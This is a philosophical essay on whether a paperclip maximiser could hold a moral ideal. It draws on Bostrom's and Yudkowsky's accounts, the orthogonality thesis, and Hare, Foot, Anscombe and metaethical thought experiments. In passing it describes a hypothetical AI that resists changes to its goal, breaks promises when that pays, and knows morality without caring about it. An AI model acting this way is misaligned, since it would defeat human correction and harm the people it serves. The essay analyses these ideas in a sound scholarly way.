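# Could a Paperclip Maximiser Have a Moral Ideal?

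## What is a paperclip maximiser, and what is it to have a moral ideal?

A paperclip maximiser is an imagined agent, of any level of intelligence, whose only final goal is that there be as many paperclips as possible. A final goal is one an agent pursues for its own sake, not as a means to something else. A student who waits tables to pay for a degree, for example, wants the wages as a means. Writers on artificial intelligence use the paperclip maximiser to show that a very capable machine might aim at something people find worthless. It is also a useful test case for metaethics, the branch of philosophy that asks what moral judgements are, whether any of them are true, and whether and how they motivate those who make them.

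People who have a moral ideal usually think they ought to live up to it, feel some pull toward doing so, and take it to apply to them even when the pull is weak. An agent that cares only about paperclips might have some of these attitudes without the others. For example, it might know that it ought to worship a righteous God but not care. Whether such an agent has a moral ideal depends partly on what a paperclip maximiser is and partly on what "moral ideal" means.

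### How the maximiser chooses

Nick Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gave an early published version of the example. He described a superintelligence, an intellect far beyond the best human minds in practically every field, whose only goal is to make paperclips and who would resist any attempt to change that goal. Multicore, Dixon-Luinenburg and Raemon, in *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, trace the first mention to a mailing list post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI. They say paperclips were chosen because nobody is likely to build such a machine and because paperclips stir little emotion, unlike curing cancer or winning wars. Yudkowsky has since said that he meant a machine whose internal processes settle on a strange goal that nobody gave it, though many readers took the story to be about programmers who specify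 the wrong goal. The origin of the goal makes no difference for metaethical purposes.

What matters is the decision procedure. Yudkowsky, in *Paperclip maximizer*, defines the agent as one that outputs whichever action it believes will lead to the greatest number of paperclips. It predicts what would follow from each action, works out how many paperclips to expect in each case, and takes the action with the highest figure. In his more exact version the quantity also depends on how long the paperclips last:

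U = t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ

Here n is the number of paperclips that ever exist and tᵢ is the number of seconds that paperclip i lasts. For each action a, the agent estimates E[U | a], the probability-weighted average of U over the possible outcomes of a. It then takes the action with the highest estimate. The agent need not be able to examine every possible action, but it must always prefer, of any two actions it has evaluated, the one with the higher estimate.

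Suppose a maximiser has borrowed a coil of wire from a neighbour and promised to return it tomorrow, and that all paperclips last equally long. If it keeps the wire, it has a 90 per cent chance of making 3,000 paperclips and a 10 per cent chance of making none, because the neighbour might come round and wreck the workshop. The expected total is 2,700. If it returns the wire, it makes 2,000 from its own stock and has an 80 per cent chance of being lent another coil, enough for 2,000 more. The expected total is then 2,000 + 1,600 = 3,600, so it returns the wire. But if the neighbour is moving abroad in the morning, there will be no second loan. Returning the wire then yields only 2,000, so the maximiser keeps it. In both cases, the promise affects the calculation only through what the neighbour will do.

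The maximiser would use the same procedure to decide whether to change itself. Yudkowsky points out that it would not give itself a different goal, because it would expect fewer paperclips to result. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) allows some exceptions. For instance, an agent whose trading partners can inspect its goals might adopt honouring its commitments as a new final goal, since otherwise it would miss out on deals. A maximiser that did this would do it for the sake of paperclips, and afterwards it would no longer be a pure paperclip maximiser.

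### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom holds that an agent could in principle have almost any final goal, however clever or stupid it is. He calls this the orthogonality thesis, and pictures intelligence and final goals as perpendicular axes of a graph, where a possible agent could sit at almost any point. He therefore rejects the feeling some people have, on meeting the example, that nothing so clever could want something so stupid.

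Bostrom's argument depends heavily on what he means by intelligence, which is roughly instrumental rationality, or skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. It doesn't include good judgement about which ends are worth having. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except for those that will fall on a Tuesday. The man prefers great suffering on a Tuesday to the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, because he needs only the weaker point that the man might still plan superbly.

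In *Orthogonality Thesis*, Yudkowsky argues for the thesis by imagining aliens who offer a million dollars for every paperclip. People would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many. They would need to know how many paperclips a given policy yields and how to find a policy that yields a lot, and a paperclip maximiser needs to answer only these same questions. It is hard to see why an agent that acts on the answers directly, without being paid, would be any worse at finding them. Yudkowsky therefore defends a strong form of the thesis, on which pursuing a goal for its own sake adds no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself.

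Stuart Armstrong concedes in *General Purpose Intelligence* that the orthogonality thesis is false if read completely literally. An agent that wants to be much less efficient will not stay intelligent for long, and an agent whose goal is so complex that checking it takes twenty years would be severely impaired. Armstrong defends the narrower claim that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, so long as the goal is of feasible complexity and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence. Maximising paperclips easily meets both conditions. Whether anyone is likely to build such an agent is a separate question, and *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticises advocates who infer from the possibility of unfriendly AI that it is probable. This criticism has some force in debates about risk, but it does not affect whether a maximiser could coherently have a moral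 ideal, because that question only requires a maximiser to be possible.

The thesis also makes no claim about what is good. Yudkowsky calls it descriptive, because someone who says that paperclip maximisers are possible is not thereby favouring paperclips or claiming that all moralities are equally well founded. The thesis is compatible with moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or wants. Bostrom argues that it could hold even if there were moral facts that motivate anyone who fully comprehends them, because an agent might reason flawlessly about how to achieve its goals and still lack whatever further faculty full comprehension requires.

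That defence keeps a paperclip maximiser possible by allowing that such an agent might not understand morality. Orthogonality alone therefore does not show that an agent could understand morality completely and still care only for paperclips. Some philosophers also hold that rational agency itself commits an agent to morality.

### Indifference and ignorance

The maximiser is a value-indifferent agent, meaning that its final goals give no weight to human values or morality. It may still know all about them, and a capable maximiser would have good reason to learn, because people can obstruct it, trade with it or switch it off, and what they do depends partly on what they think is right. In the case of the borrowed wire, for example, a maximiser that did not know how people react to broken promises would miscalculate.

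In *Orthogonality*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the point with a machine that produces tiny titanium cubes. Once it was smart enough, they write, it could "ace a written exam on ethics", and it would probably be much better than people at calculating which action is the most moral. But it would choose its actions by how many cubes they create. Bostrom made the same distinction in 2003. He thought a superintelligence could answer ethical questions more accurately than people can, in so far as those questions have correct answers that reasoning can reach, but its original motivations would be up to its designers.

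However, a candidate can get full marks in the exam either by working out what is right or by predicting what the examiners will accept. An anthropologist who knows a community's food taboos well can likewise predict which dishes its members will refuse, without thinking it wrong to eat them. Yudkowsky describes a similar maximiser, which can predict with extreme accuracy what people will say and think about goodness but computes only facts about paperclips when it chooses. Such an agent knows every human moral verdict but has so far made no moral judgement of its own. Whether it could make one depends on what a moral judgement is.

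### Judgement, motivation, reasons and authority

Suppose Anna has promised to help a friend move house on Saturday. Saturday comes, it is raining, and she does not feel like going.

Anna's moral judgement is her own verdict that she morally ought to go. It differs from her prediction that the friend will be angry and from her knowledge that people disapprove of broken promises. She could accept both and still think she is free to stay at home this time. Her motivation is whatever inclines her to act.

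According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2006) entry on moral motivation, our moral judgements typically motivate us at least to some degree, although we do not always behave as we think we ought. So Anna, grumbling, probably feels some pull toward the door. Wallace and Kiesewetter (2024), in *Practical Reason*, make a similar point about deliberation in general, that reflection about action itself directly moves people to act. Philosophers disagree about whether judgement and motivation are necessarily linked. *Normative Judgments Motivation and Evolution* defines motivational internalism as the view that anyone who makes a genuine normative judgement necessarily has some motivation to act on it, and motivational externalism as the view that a genuine judgement can come with no motivation at all.

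A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an action, whether or not the agent acts on it. If Anna promised to go somewhere, most people would say that her promise is a reason for her to go. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016), most contemporary philosophers of action start by distinguishing normative reasons from motivating reasons, which are roughly the reasons for which someone acts. If Anna goes only because there will be pizza afterwards, the promise is a normative reason for her to go and the pizza is her motivating reason. If she has forgotten the promise, she neither judges that it gives her a reason to go nor feels moved by it, but it still seems to count in favour of her going.

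Normative authority is harder to define, because anyone can make up a rule. A requirement has normative authority when it gives the agent a genuine reason to comply, beyond its being a rule of some practice. Suppose a club that Anna never joined has a rule that everyone in town must wear a green hat on Saturdays. The rule applies to her by its own terms, but it gives her no reason to wear the hat. Most people think that the duty to keep promises does have this authority, and that it still binds Anna when she would rather stay in bed.

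Moral realism does not by itself settle whether morality has authority. Someone could believe that Anna morally ought to go, and that this is true regardless of what anyone thinks, yet still wonder whether that truth gives a reason to a person who cares nothing for promises.

### Three readings of "moral ideal"

The phrase "moral ideal" may refer to what an agent pursues, what it accepts or what binds it, so people who argue about whether a maximiser has one can easily talk past one another. This report separates the three senses only for clarity, and its labels for them are not standard terms in the literature.

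A *moral ideal as goal* is whatever the agent pursues above all else. People speak this way when they say that a man's ideal was the revolution, or his firm, and judge by what he gave up for it. Conduct is good evidence of an ideal in this sense. By Armstrong's informal test, an agent has a goal if it achieves similar outcomes from very different starting positions. An agent that ends up making ice cream in any circumstances therefore has ice cream among its goals, whether or not it thinks ice cream morally admirable.

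A *moral ideal as accepted standard* is a standard that the agent itself judges it morally ought to meet. Conduct is much weaker evidence that an agent has an ideal in this sense, since people fall short of standards they sincerely accept. A *moral ideal as binding standard* is a standard that in fact applies to the agent, whatever it thinks or wants. An agent could have an ideal in this sense without being aware of it, as Anna is unaware of her duty once she has forgotten the promise.

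One person can have a different ideal on each reading. Imagine that a collector spends all his free time and spare money on rare stamps. He believes he ought to visit his sick brother but never does. Collecting stamps is his ideal as goal, and caring for his brother is part of his ideal as accepted standard. He also once cheated a dealer out of a large sum and has persuaded himself that he owes nothing. If he is wrong about that, repaying the dealer belongs only to his ideal as binding standard.

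Imagine two paperclip maximisers. The first forecasts human moral verdicts but makes no moral judgements. The second is exactly like it, except that it also sincerely judges that it ought to keep its promises, though this judgement has no effect on what it does. Both keep the wire when the neighbour moves abroad, and nobody could tell them apart by watching their choices. They have the same ideal on the goal reading, but only the second has an ideal in the sense of an accepted standard. If some duty to return borrowed property binds every agent, it binds both of them. It remains open whether the second maximiser is even possible, and whether any duty could bind either of them.

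| Reading | An agent has a moral ideal if | Question for the paperclip maximiser |
|---|---|---|
| Moral ideal as goal | there is something it pursues above all else | Is pursuing paperclips above all else enough to make them a *moral* ideal? |
| Moral ideal as accepted standard | it judges that it morally ought to meet some standard | Can it sincerely make such a judgement and remain entirely unmoved? |
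| Moral ideal as binding standard | some moral standard in fact applies to it, whatever it thinks or wants | Can a duty bind it, and give it a reason to act, if the duty could never move it? |

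## Could making paperclips itself be a moral ideal?

A paperclip maximiser pursues paperclips above all else, so it has an ideal in the sense of a goal. Whether that goal could count as a moral ideal depends on what makes a principle moral. Some philosophers think a principle is moral because of the way a person holds it. Others think it must also be about the right sort of thing, which paperclips do not seem to be.

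### Hare and the fanatic

The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare took the formal view. He held that a person's principle is a moral one if it is universal, prescriptive and overriding, whatever its content.

A universal principle applies to every case that is alike in the relevant respects, whoever is in each role. The online essay *Richard M Hare* gives the example of a promise. It would be a mistake in reasoning to say that it is morally wrong for me to break a particular promise to you, but not for you to break the same promise to me when our roles are exactly reversed. A prescriptive principle works as an instruction, so anyone who sincerely accepts it acts on it when able. Someone who calls a thing "good" and means only that other people call it good is using the word in what Hare called inverted commas. An overriding principle takes precedence over the person's other principles when they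 conflict. The encyclopedia entry *Hare, Richard M. (1919–2002)* illustrates this with Captain Bligh, who thinks he is morally obliged to have a sailor called Burkitt flogged. He also objects to the flogging on aesthetic grounds, because Burkitt's groans would sully the pure air of the Pacific, but his moral principle overrides this objection.

Universality and prescriptivity together gave Hare a way to argue with Bligh. If Burkitt ought to be flogged, anyone in relevantly similar circumstances ought to be flogged too. Bligh must therefore accept the instruction "Let me be flogged if I am in Burkitt's position". Most people in his place could not accept it, and would have to give up the judgement that Burkitt ought to be flogged. A few could, because they care more about flogging the disobedient than about avoiding a flogging themselves. Hare called such people fanatics. His most extreme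 example was a Nazi who wants all Jews dead and sincerely accepts that he should die too if he turns out to be a Jew.

In *Toleration and Fanaticism*, Hare (1963) sets out the arguments a liberal can bring against the fanatic, who will trample on everyone's interests, including his own, for the sake of an ideal. Hare counts the pursuit of ideals as part of morality in the broad sense, alongside the reconciling of people's interests, so the fanatic is a moral agent with a moral ideal. This result was awkward for Hare, whose life's ambition, in his own words quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare*, was "to find a way of answering moral questions rationally". He later argued that anyone who fully imagined being in the victim's position, with the victim's desires, would come to share the victim's preferences about that position. If so, fanaticism is much harder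 to keep up.

The maximiser looks like a perfect fanatic. Suppose its own casing holds enough steel for 50,000 paperclips, and a rival maximiser with better machinery wants the metal. If scrapping itself raises the expected number of paperclips, it will do so, and so it would pass its own version of Bligh's test. Hare's later argument has little force against it either. The maximiser can work out exactly how much a person would hate to lose the family car to a paperclip factory, but that knowledge only improves its forecasts. Hare could reply that forecasting someone's distress is not the same as fully imagining it, but the maximiser's decision procedure doesn't require it to do more than forecast.

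### Does the maximiser prescribe anything?

The maximiser trivially meets the overriding condition, since it has no other final goal for paperclips to override. Its goal is also impersonal, in that it wants there to be paperclips whoever makes them, but this is not enough to meet the universal condition. Universality in Hare's sense is a feature of judgements about what people ought to do, and a goal can mention nobody by name without being such a judgement. For example, a man can want it to rain everywhere without judging that anybody ought to do anything.

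It is harder to say whether the maximiser prescribes. It will give instructions, such as telling factory workers to make more paperclips, but only because it expects paperclips to result. If the workers made paperclips whenever they were told to make staples, it would tell them to make staples.

A defender of the formal view can appeal to what the maximiser prefers rather than what it says. Hare thought that to want something is, roughly, to accept the instruction "let it happen". The maximiser wants every agent in the universe, not only itself, to do whatever leads to the most paperclips, and one could call that a universal prescription. This is the best case for saying that it has a moral ideal by Hare's criteria.

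However, people who prescribe a standard usually also think that those who depart from it have done wrong. Suppose two factory workers each ruin a box of paperclips, one because he came to work drunk and the other because a bee stung him. The foreman thinks the drunk man did wrong and the other was unlucky. The maximiser counts two lost boxes and calculates which man is more likely to lose a third. It will scold either man if scolding works, without thinking that either is to blame. If "prescribing" covers preferences of this kind, anything with strong enough preferences about how the world goes has a morality.

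Someone could build a different machine, the paperclip zealot, that does meet all three conditions. It would sincerely judge that everyone ought to make as many paperclips as possible, fault those who do not, and fault itself when it wastes wire. If Hare is right, the zealot would have a moral ideal, however silly the ideal is.

### Foot on clasping one's hands

Hare had a good argument for leaving content out. In *The Language of Morals* (1952), he imagines a missionary who lands on an island with a grammar book that gives the local word for "good". He finds that the islanders apply it to people who are bold and burly and collect more scalps than average. The translation still seems correct, because the islanders use the word to commend people, as the missionary does, even though they commend different people. By the same reasoning, one might translate the word the zealot applies to paperclip-making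 as "morally good".

Philippa Foot, also at Oxford, thought this gave the individual far too much freedom. Foot (1958), in *Moral Arguments*, describes Hare's picture of moral reasoning as a syllogism. An evaluative premise classes some kind of thing as good or bad, a factual premise says that the present case is of that kind, and the moral conclusion follows. The zealot can reason in this way as well as anyone:

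1. Whatever increases the number of paperclips is good.
2. Melting down this ambulance would increase the number of paperclips.
3. So melting down this ambulance is good.

The argument is valid, and on Hare's view the only test of the first premise is whether the zealot can consistently stand by it. Philippa Foot called positions of this type the "private enterprise theory of moral criteria" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Philippa Foot*, 2018).

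In "Moral Beliefs" (1959), Foot argued against it by comparing goodness with pride. If I am proud of winning the prize for the best pumpkin and then learn that someone else's pumpkin won, I cannot intelligibly stay proud of winning. What I am proud of also has to be some kind of achievement or advantage. It would make no sense to be proud of laying one hand on the other three times in an hour without a special background, such as recovering from a stroke, when the movement might be difficult and an important step toward getting better. So pride takes more than a certain inner glow, because "even feelings are logically vulnerable to facts".

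Foot then imagines a man who thinks it is a duty to clasp his hands three times in an hour and who praises other people for doing it. He has the attitude that Hare requires. But Foot thinks we would have no reason to take his claims as moral judgements until he connected hand-clasping with human good or harm. She holds that without that connection, it is logically impossible to regard the practice as morally good. Foot later changed her mind about whether morality gives everyone a reason to act, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she never gave up the view that facts about human life determine the content of morality.

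People have supplied a special background for paperclips. In 1998, pupils at a middle school in Whitwell, Tennessee, set out to collect six million of them, one for each Jew the Nazis murdered. It is easy to see a moral ideal in that, but the pupils wanted the paperclips as a memorial and would presumably have collected buttons if buttons had served as well. Likewise, if the zealot explained that paperclips commemorate the dead or keep hospital records in order, it would no longer be aiming at paperclips for their own sake. If it offered no explanation, Foot would deny that its ideal was moral. If paperclips happened to benefit people without the zealot caring, some of its actions might be good, but the benefit would not be part of its ideal.

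One could fairly object that Foot drew the line too tightly. A person who thinks it wrong to cut down the last redwoods, even if no one would ever miss them, seems to be making a moral judgement. But a redwood can flourish or sicken, so one could widen Foot's condition to cover the good of any living thing and still exclude paperclips. A formalist might also say that this is only a quarrel about the word "moral". The quarrel matters to Hare, though, because his island example is more plausible given a background he doesn't mention. Scalps are evidence of courage in battle, and a tribe with dangerous neighbours has good reason to value courage. If the islanders instead applied their word only to people who clasped their hands three times in an hour, and couldn't say why, the missionary would probably start to doubt that his grammar book had translated the word correctly.

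Foot's argument does not show that an ideal has to be moral. P. F. Strawson's *Social Morality and Individual Ideal* lists ways of life that can strike a person, at one time or another, as uniquely satisfying. They include devotion to duty and to the service of others, but also contemplation, dominance and power, and the cultivation of "an exquisite sense of the luxurious". The last two are hardly moral, but a person can still hold them as ideals. That person sees some value in them, however, and it is not obvious that the maximiser sees any in paperclips.

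### Whether whatever we pursue, we pursue as good

According to an old doctrine called the guise of the good, whatever an agent pursues, it pursues as good in some way. If that is true, an agent cannot have a goal without approving of it in some way, so even the plain maximiser has part of what it takes to have an ideal.

In *Intention* (1957), G. E. M. Anscombe supports this with the example of a man who says he wants a saucer of mud. When we ask what he wants it for, he says that he doesn't want it for anything and just wants it. Anscombe thinks we cannot make sense of this until he tells us what is desirable about a saucer of mud. The answer need not be noble. He might like the smell, or the mud might come from the riverbank where he played as a boy. But if he insists that nothing about it is desirable, we can no longer make sense of the idea that he wants it.

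A human collector of paperclips could mention how they shine or how neatly they stack, while the maximiser could only repeat that it aims for there to be more of them. Its behaviour is still understandable, since anyone who knows its goal and beliefs can predict what it will do, but it has no answer to Anscombe's question. One may conclude either that the maximiser does not want paperclips the way people want things, or that an agent can pursue something without seeing any good in it.

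The classic test case is Satan in Milton's *Paradise Lost*, who declares, "Evil, be thou my Good". He seems to choose evil because it is evil. Anscombe thought the line was intelligible, but only because we can ask Satan what is good about evil being his good. He might answer that goodness is slavish and inglorious, and that rejecting it keeps his will free. He would then still be pursuing his liberty as something good. Milton's text gives this reading some support, because Satan immediately adds that evil will let him share an empire with the king of heaven.

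J. David Velleman, in "The Guise of the Good" (1992), complained that this produces a rather "sappy" Satan who at heart still loves the good. A properly perverse Satan would want evil without finding anything good in it. Velleman also pointed out that a young child can want things long before it has any idea that things can be worth wanting. He thought that to desire something is to treat it as something to be brought about, which falls short of judging it good. Michael Stocker, in "Desiring the Bad" (1979), argued that desire and approval don't always go together. An exhausted or despairing person may see clearly that something is good and have no desire for it, and people sometimes want to do harm because it is harm.

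Defenders of the doctrine can usually point to some good that a human agent sees in his action. A man who wants to hurt his enemy, for example, may think that revenge would be satisfying or that his enemy deserves it. The maximiser is a clearer counterexample, because its decision procedure is stipulated and includes no judgement that paperclips are good. A defender might answer that ranking an outcome highest is the same as seeing it as good. But then "good" means only "what the agent goes for", and the doctrine no longer shows that the agent approves of anything. A defender might instead deny that the maximiser acts at all, but this is hard to accept when it can plan for centuries and bargain with its neighbours.

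Even if the guise of the good were true, it would not give the maximiser a moral ideal. Anscombe allowed for many forms of good, and someone who eats a pear because it is sweet sees something good in it without thinking that eating it is a moral matter. We therefore need one argument to get from pursuing a thing to approving of it, and another to get from approving of it to approving of it morally. The maximiser's goal provides neither, so having that goal is not enough to give it an ideal, let alone a moral one.

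### The pebble-sorters

Yudkowsky also denies that making paperclips is the maximiser's morality, but his reason concerns what moral words refer to. His parable *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* describes a species that cares above all about building correct heaps of pebbles and scattering incorrect ones. The pebble-sorters cannot say what makes a heap correct. Three thousand years ago, a leader called Biko declared that a heap of 91 was correct. Over the centuries, educated pebble-sorters came to feel that it was not, and they eventually scattered every such heap, including Biko's own. Later, two countries fought a nuclear war over heaps of 1,957, until a philosopher ended it by putting a heap of 103 next to a heap of 19.

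The correct heaps are the ones with a prime number of pebbles, though the pebble-sorters have not worked this out. Biko was wrong because 91 is 7 × 13, and the philosopher's display was persuasive because 1,957 is 19 × 103. Some pebble-sorters, the Heap Relativists, infer from these disputes that no heap is really correct or incorrect and that opinions have merely drifted. They are mistaken, because 91 was not prime even when everyone admired Biko's heap.

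Yudkowsky thinks that human moral words work in much the same way. "Right" refers to a particular standard that gives weight to things like fairness, compassion and the lives of sentient beings, and is far more complicated than being prime. People have not fully worked out what this standard requires and can be wrong about it. The pebble-sorters' word, which he writes as "p-right", refers to a different standard. If they split a heap of 38 into two heaps of 19, both species can agree that this was p-right and that there was nothing morally right about it.

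He also holds that two parties disagree only if they are talking about the same thing and could be mistaken about it, so the maximiser does not disagree with us about morality. It can know that it is wrong to melt down an ambulance while someone needs it, and we can know that doing so would yield more paperclips. We are answering different questions, one about what is right and the other about what leads to the most paperclips, and we may both be correct. Yudkowsky warns against assuming that human opponents are also answering a different question from ours. He suggests that even a psychopath might share our moral standard if he would choose, once fully informed, to take a pill that made him care about other people.

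A relativist will reply that Yudkowsky's account is suspiciously symmetrical, because the pebble-sorters could swap "right" and "p-right" in everything he says and it would be just as true. The relativist will add that we could equally say there is a human morality, a pebble-sorter morality and a paperclip morality. Someone who insisted that only pounds sterling were money, and that the Japanese merely had "y-money", would be confusing his own currency with money in general.

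Yudkowsky answers that he is no relativist, because the standard he means by "right" does not depend on what anyone wants. If a drug made everyone on Earth enjoy cruelty, cruelty would still be wrong. This is a good answer to the charge that morality is whatever people happen to favour, but it does not explain why only one of the standards should be called morality. The relativist also needs to explain what makes human morality and paperclip morality two examples of one kind. The yen and the pound are both money because people use both to pay for things and to store wealth. If human and paperclip morality have in common only that each is somebody's highest goal, the relativist has returned to the formal view in its weakest form, without even Hare's requirement that the agent prescribe anything.

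*Pluralistic Moral Reductionism*, an essay from the same online forum as the parable, recommends asking what a speaker means by a moral word and then answering that question. We can treat the word "sound" the same way. A falling tree that nobody hears makes a sound if "sound" means vibrations in the air, but not if it means an auditory experience. Similarly, if the maximiser's "morality" means its highest goal, then making paperclips is its morality. If "morality" means a standard that has to do with the good of living things, then it isn't. This is sensible advice for anyone who has already decided what to mean, but it doesn't settle whether two parties who use moral words by different standards are really disagreeing.

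### Moral Twin Earth

In the early 1990s, Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons designed a thought experiment to test this, adapting one by Hilary Putnam. Putnam had imagined a planet just like Earth except that the clear liquid in its lakes is not H₂O but another compound, XYZ. People there use the word "water" to refer to XYZ. A visitor from Earth who told them "That isn't water" would not be contradicting them, because the visitor uses the word to refer to H₂O.

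The inhabitants of Moral Twin Earth use "right" and "wrong" much as we do, to decide what to do and to judge one another. But suppose our use of these words ultimately follows facts about the consequences of actions, while theirs follows facts about duties that hold regardless of the consequences. Perhaps they also feel guilt more readily than we do, and sympathy less. Now imagine an Earth doctor breaks a promise to one patient to spare several others great pain. We say she acted rightly, and visitors from Moral Twin Earth say she did not. If moral words worked like "water", the two sides would mean different things by "right" and so would not be disagreeing. Horgan and Timmons think they clearly do disagree, and conclude that people can mean the same thing by "right" even when different facts govern how they use it.

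This is a problem for any theory on which "right" just means the standard that the speaker follows in using it, and Yudkowsky's account seems to be one. Janice Dowell has objected that we should not put much trust in our intuitions about what words mean in a language none of us speaks. Her objection is reasonable, and it applies even more strongly to the pebble-sorters' language.

The pebble-sorters do, however, use "correct" in many of the ways we use "right". They argue about what is correct, feel regret when they find they were wrong, and believe that what is correct settles what they should do. If a shared role were enough to give the two words the same meaning, the pebble-sorters would disagree with us about how to live, and Yudkowsky would be wrong to say that they only answer a different question. But Horgan and Timmons varied the content of morality only a little. Their visitors care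 about duties and promises, which Foot would readily accept as moral matters, so the example gives little support to the idea that a word could keep the same meaning if it were only ever about heaps of pebbles.

The same doubt applies to the zealot, which thinks that everyone who fails to make paperclips has gone wrong. If its "ought" means what ours does, it disagrees with us and is badly mistaken. If not, it has its own standard, and "moral" is probably the wrong word for it. The plain maximiser is a simpler case because it makes no claim about what anyone ought to do, so we have no claim to contradict. We may still have to fight it for the ambulance, but that conflict would not involve a disagreement.

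## Could it know that it ought to worship a righteous God and not care?

A plain paperclip maximiser makes no claim about what anyone ought to do. But suppose a maximiser has learned a moral truth, and knows it as a truth rather than as something people happen to believe. The following case is invented, and makes that truth as weighty as possible:

1. A righteous God exists.
2. Every agent owes him worship, including the maximiser.
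3. The maximiser knows both of these things.
4. Its only final goal is that there be as many paperclips as possible.

This maximiser knows more than the anthropologist who can predict which dishes a community will refuse. It knows that believers think they ought to worship, that they are right, and that it ought to worship too. The New Testament letter of James mentions demons who believe in God and shudder, whereas the maximiser believes without shuddering. If an agent can make a moral judgement and remain entirely unmoved, the maximiser pursues one ideal as its goal and accepts a different one as a standard that binds it.

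### What an hour of worship costs

Suppose the maximiser's factory makes 1,000 paperclips an hour and stands idle whenever the maximiser worships. At first the maximiser thinks there is about an even chance that it owes God an hour of worship. It keeps working, because an hour of work makes 1,000 paperclips and an hour of worship makes none. Then it finds a proof and becomes certain that it owes him the hour. The proof changes neither the possible numbers of paperclips nor their probabilities, so the maximiser still keeps working.

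A priest who wanted the maximiser to worship would do better to offer it a reward. Suppose it could make 1,000 paperclips in the hour that worship takes, and it comes to believe that God gives 5,000 paperclips to worshippers with probability 0.3. The expected reward is 0.3 × 5,000 = 1,500 paperclips, which is 500 more than it would make by working, so it worships. In general, if it could make c paperclips in the hour and God gives R paperclips with probability p, it worships when pR is greater than c. With these figures, it worships if p is above 0.2. A threat works equally well. If God instead destroys 5,000 paperclips belonging to anyone who refuses, again with probability 0.3, then an hour of work yields 1,000 − 1,500 = −500 paperclips and worship yields 0, so worship is again better by 500.

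The duty doesn't affect the maximiser's decision in either case. It would still kneel for the 500 paperclips even if it thought it owed God nothing. It would be like the people in Yudkowsky's example who make paperclips only for the aliens' money.

The forum post *Could an AI be Religious?* describes a maximiser that gives Catholicism a 0.05 per cent chance of being true and expects infinitely many paperclips if it converts the world. Any probability above zero then gives an infinite expected total, so the maximiser becomes a missionary. But it can as easily imagine a god who rewards it with infinitely many paperclips for keeping people out of church. One reply under the post is that the existence of religions is at least weak evidence for the first god over the second. Even so, if both gods have some chance of existing, both expected totals are infinite, and a rule that picks the higher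 total cannot choose between them. Even as a missionary, this maximiser promotes religion only to get paperclips and has no reverence for God.

To test whether the duty alone would move the maximiser, the case needs a fifth stipulation:

5. Apart from the time it takes, worship makes no difference to how many paperclips there will be, and the maximiser knows this.

This leaves God free to punish the maximiser in ways it doesn't mind. It would not object to torment as such, but an eternity in hell would stop it from making paperclips. God could therefore send it to hell only if somebody else made the paperclips it would have made.

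The fifth stipulation also explains why the God in the case has to be righteous and not merely mighty. The maximiser would worship a tyrant who could melt down the factory, but few people would say that he deserved it. Bayne and Nagasawa (2006), in *The grounds of worship*, write that worshipping God for his power or knowledge "seems to smack of fascism". They also reject what they call the big-stick strategy, on which people should worship God because he will punish them if they don't. We would still need to know what justifies the punishment. Something like righteousness is needed to explain why the maximiser ought to worship, since power can explain only why it would. Righteousness could still affect the maximiser's calculations, because a righteous God keeps his word, so his offer of paperclips would be more credible than a swindler's. The maximiser therefore has to know that God has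 made no such offer.

### God as one's highest ideal

Some people use "God" in a way that makes the case impossible. The psychologist Jordan Peterson has said that a person's God is the highest ideal they hold, consciously or unconsciously. In *God Is Great*, an essay for effective altruists, Madhi Complex (2021) describes God as "the agent arising out of our highest moral ideals".

On Peterson's definition, the maximiser's God would be paperclips, or perhaps the greatest possible number of them. It could not then be indifferent to God, because God would be the thing it cares about most. *God Is Great*, however, defines God in terms of moral ideals. If Foot was right that a moral ideal must have some connection with human good or harm, paperclips do not qualify, and the maximiser has no God.

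The maximiser is devoted to paperclips but does not look up to them, which is a further difficulty with treating them as something to worship. Bayne and Nagasawa doubt the old story that the Pythagoreans worshipped numbers, partly because people can find numbers mysterious and beautiful but can hardly take toward them the moral attitudes that worship usually involves. They point out that people who worship rocks and trees regard them as agents of a kind.

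A reader of *God Is Great* complained that the essay could have called the universe "Yargle" and lost nothing. The author replied that it is worth examining how people have used the word "God" and what purpose the concept has served. That is a fair reason to study the word, and a person's highest ideal may well serve some of the purposes that God serves in a believer's life. But a believer who says she has failed God usually means that she has failed someone whose claim on her would remain even if her ideals changed, and the worship case concerns a God of this kind.

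In *God and Moral Autonomy*, the philosopher James Rachels compares "God" with a title such as "king" or "president". To recognise a being as God is to acknowledge that he has an unlimited claim on one's obedience, so Rachels concludes that we cannot recognise a being as God while setting ourselves against him. That seems to rule out the worship case. But a traitor can know that a man is the rightful king, with a claim on his allegiance, and still betray him. Rachels also suggests that calling a being God partly means giving him a place in one's devotions. In that sense the maximiser has no God, but it can still know that a perfectly good creator exists and that it owes him worship. The worship case requires only that knowledge.

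Rachels's example shows how differently people can respond to the same facts. He imagines a pacifist called McBlank, who refuses to join the army, goes to jail, makes speeches against the bomb and goes back to jail. McBlank knows nothing about war that his neighbours don't. They agree that it kills people on a vast scale and find this ominous, but it stays in the background of their lives. Rachels thinks a worshipper's beliefs about God, like McBlank's beliefs about war, change both his conduct and his idea of who he is. The maximiser is even less moved than the neighbours, because it doesn't find the facts ominous.

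### Why anyone would owe God worship

Bayne and Nagasawa note that philosophers of religion have written little about why we would have a duty to worship. They distinguish the claim that it is reasonable to worship God from the claim that it is obligatory. Michelangelo's *David* is worth admiring, but a tourist who refuses to admire it has not failed in a duty. The worship case requires worship to be obligatory, and Bayne and Nagasawa doubt every ground they consider for that obligation.

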